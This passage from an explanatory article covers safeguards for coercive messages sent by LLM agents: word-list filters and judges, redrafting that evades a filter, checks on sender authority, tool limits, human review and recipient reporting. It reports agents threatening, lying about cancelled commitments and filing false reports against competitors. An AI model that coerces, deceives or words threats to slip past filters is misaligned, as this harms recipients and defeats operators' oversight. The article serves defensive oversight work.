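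overall recall = list's recall + (1 − list's recall) × judge's recall on the messages the list missed

The judge's overall recall of 95% does not determine the last term, as these three cases show.

| How many of the judge's 50 misses the list catches | Missed by both | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 95.0% |
| 7, as independence would predict | 43 | 95.7% |
| All 50 | 0 | 100% |

The true figure is probably near the top row, where the list adds nothing to recall. The list could still save money by blocking obvious cases before the judge reads them. To find the true figure, an operator has to run the list and the judge on the same labelled messages and count the harmful ones that both miss. Luo's published results can't provide this count because the lexicon and the judges seem to have been tested on different samples.

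### Redrafting until a message passes

When a filter blocks a draft, the program can have the model write new ones until one passes. Suppose that 90% of an agent's drafts are harmless, 6% are coercive and contain listed words, and 4% are coercive but contain none. Suppose also that the filter never flags a harmless draft and that each new draft has the same chances as the first. For 10,000 messages, the drafts would turn out as follows.

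| | Harmless | Coercive, with listed words | Coercive, without listed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 first drafts | 9,000 | 600 (blocked) | 400 |
| 600 second drafts | 540 | 36 (blocked) | 24 |
| 36 third drafts | about 32 | about 2 (blocked) | about 1 |
| Messages sent in the end | about 9,574 | 0 | about 426 |

The coercive share falls from 10% to 4 ÷ (90 + 4), or about 4.3%. This is an improvement, but the filter cannot detect any of the coercion that remains. If the operator checked the sent messages with the same filter, it would find no matches, and the problem would appear solved. About 26 of the coercive messages were sent only because the program asked for another draft.

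Assuming that each draft is independent of the last favors the filter. An agent may write a threat because of its instructions or the state of a negotiation, and these don't change between drafts. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks always produce coercive drafts, 60% of them with listed words. The program would then request new drafts until the model wrote a coercive one without those words. All 1,000 tasks would still end in a coercive message, so the filter would change the wording but leave the share at 10%.

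An operator can avoid this by treating a match as a warning about the task as well as the draft. If the program held the message for human review after the first match, it would stop 600 of those 1,000 threats. The program should also log blocked drafts, because a rising match rate among first drafts may be the only visible sign that a new model or instruction has made the agent more aggressive.

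### Checks that do not depend on wording

The remaining 400 threats contain no listed words, so a longer delay or another redraft would not help. An operator can reduce the harm by controlling what the agent may decide, what it can do and which messages a person reads first.

#### Authority

In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents arrange meetings for professors and students. In one test, a student's agent was told to pressure the professor's agent into dropping an existing commitment by threatening to report the professor for discrimination. Some of its messages contained open threats, but others made only soft requests for accommodation. The pressure worked in 30% of runs when all the agents used GPT-5.4, and in 10% when one of them used Claude Opus 4.8.

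Lies worked better. When one agent falsely told another that a commitment had been cancelled, the recipient changed its calendar in every run with GPT-5.4 and in 20% to 30% of the runs that included Opus. Such a lie can't be detected from its wording, but the recipient could have asked whether the sender had the authority to cancel the commitment.

Chugh and colleagues propose that agents sign their messages so recipients can verify who sent them. A separate step would then check each message against the sender's authority and agreed rules, such as who may postpone a meeting. They have not tested this design, and they expect the extra checks to slow communication.

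A company could apply the same idea to its own agent's outgoing messages. A purchasing agent, for example, may be allowed to negotiate prices for future orders but not to change the payment date of an invoice the company already owes. If the agent must enter every offer in a form with fields for the price, the invoice and the payment date, a simple program can check the form against the accounts and block any offer that changes that date. This works only if the message to the supplier matches the form, so the program should either write the message from the form or have a judge compare the two.

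#### Tools

The agent's tools determine which threats it can carry out. If the accounts system pays every approved invoice on its due date and the purchasing agent cannot stop it, the agent could still send the same message, but the supplier would be paid on time. This restriction also prevents the agent from silently withholding a payment.

If an agent's tools don't let it hold payments, a person or another system has to decide when a payment should be held, for example because goods arrived damaged. But the operator can review a list of tools once and know what it permits, which is impossible for all the messages an agent might write.

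#### Review by a person

AgentTrust can hold an action for a person to review instead of blocking it, and an operator can do the same with messages. The program can select messages by what is at stake, such as every message to a supplier with an overdue invoice or every complaint about a named employee. If 150 of the agent's 10,000 monthly messages concern overdue invoices, a person could read them all, including the polite ones, with the account record open.

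The choice of categories matters because nobody reads a threat that falls outside them. Reviewers will also disagree about borderline cases, as readers in Smith and colleagues' study did about threats.

#### Complaints from recipients

Recipients often know facts the filter doesn't, so an operator might let them report messages that pressure them. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that a simple reporting system is easy to abuse. They simulated competing marketing agents, competing chatbots and fishing fleets on a shared lake, and removed any agent that another agent reported. Half the agents had been trained on harmful examples unrelated to these tasks, such as bad medical advice. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, these agents filed false reports against competitors, and the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as the ones trained on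 harmful examples.

Systems that tracked each agent's reliability over time and increased the penalty for repeated false reports were harder to exploit. The best one removed half as many well-behaved agents as the simple system while removing the same share of badly behaved ones, although no design was best in every setting. A company could use a similar record to decide which complaints about its purchasing agent to investigate first, but the supplier would already have received the threat by then.
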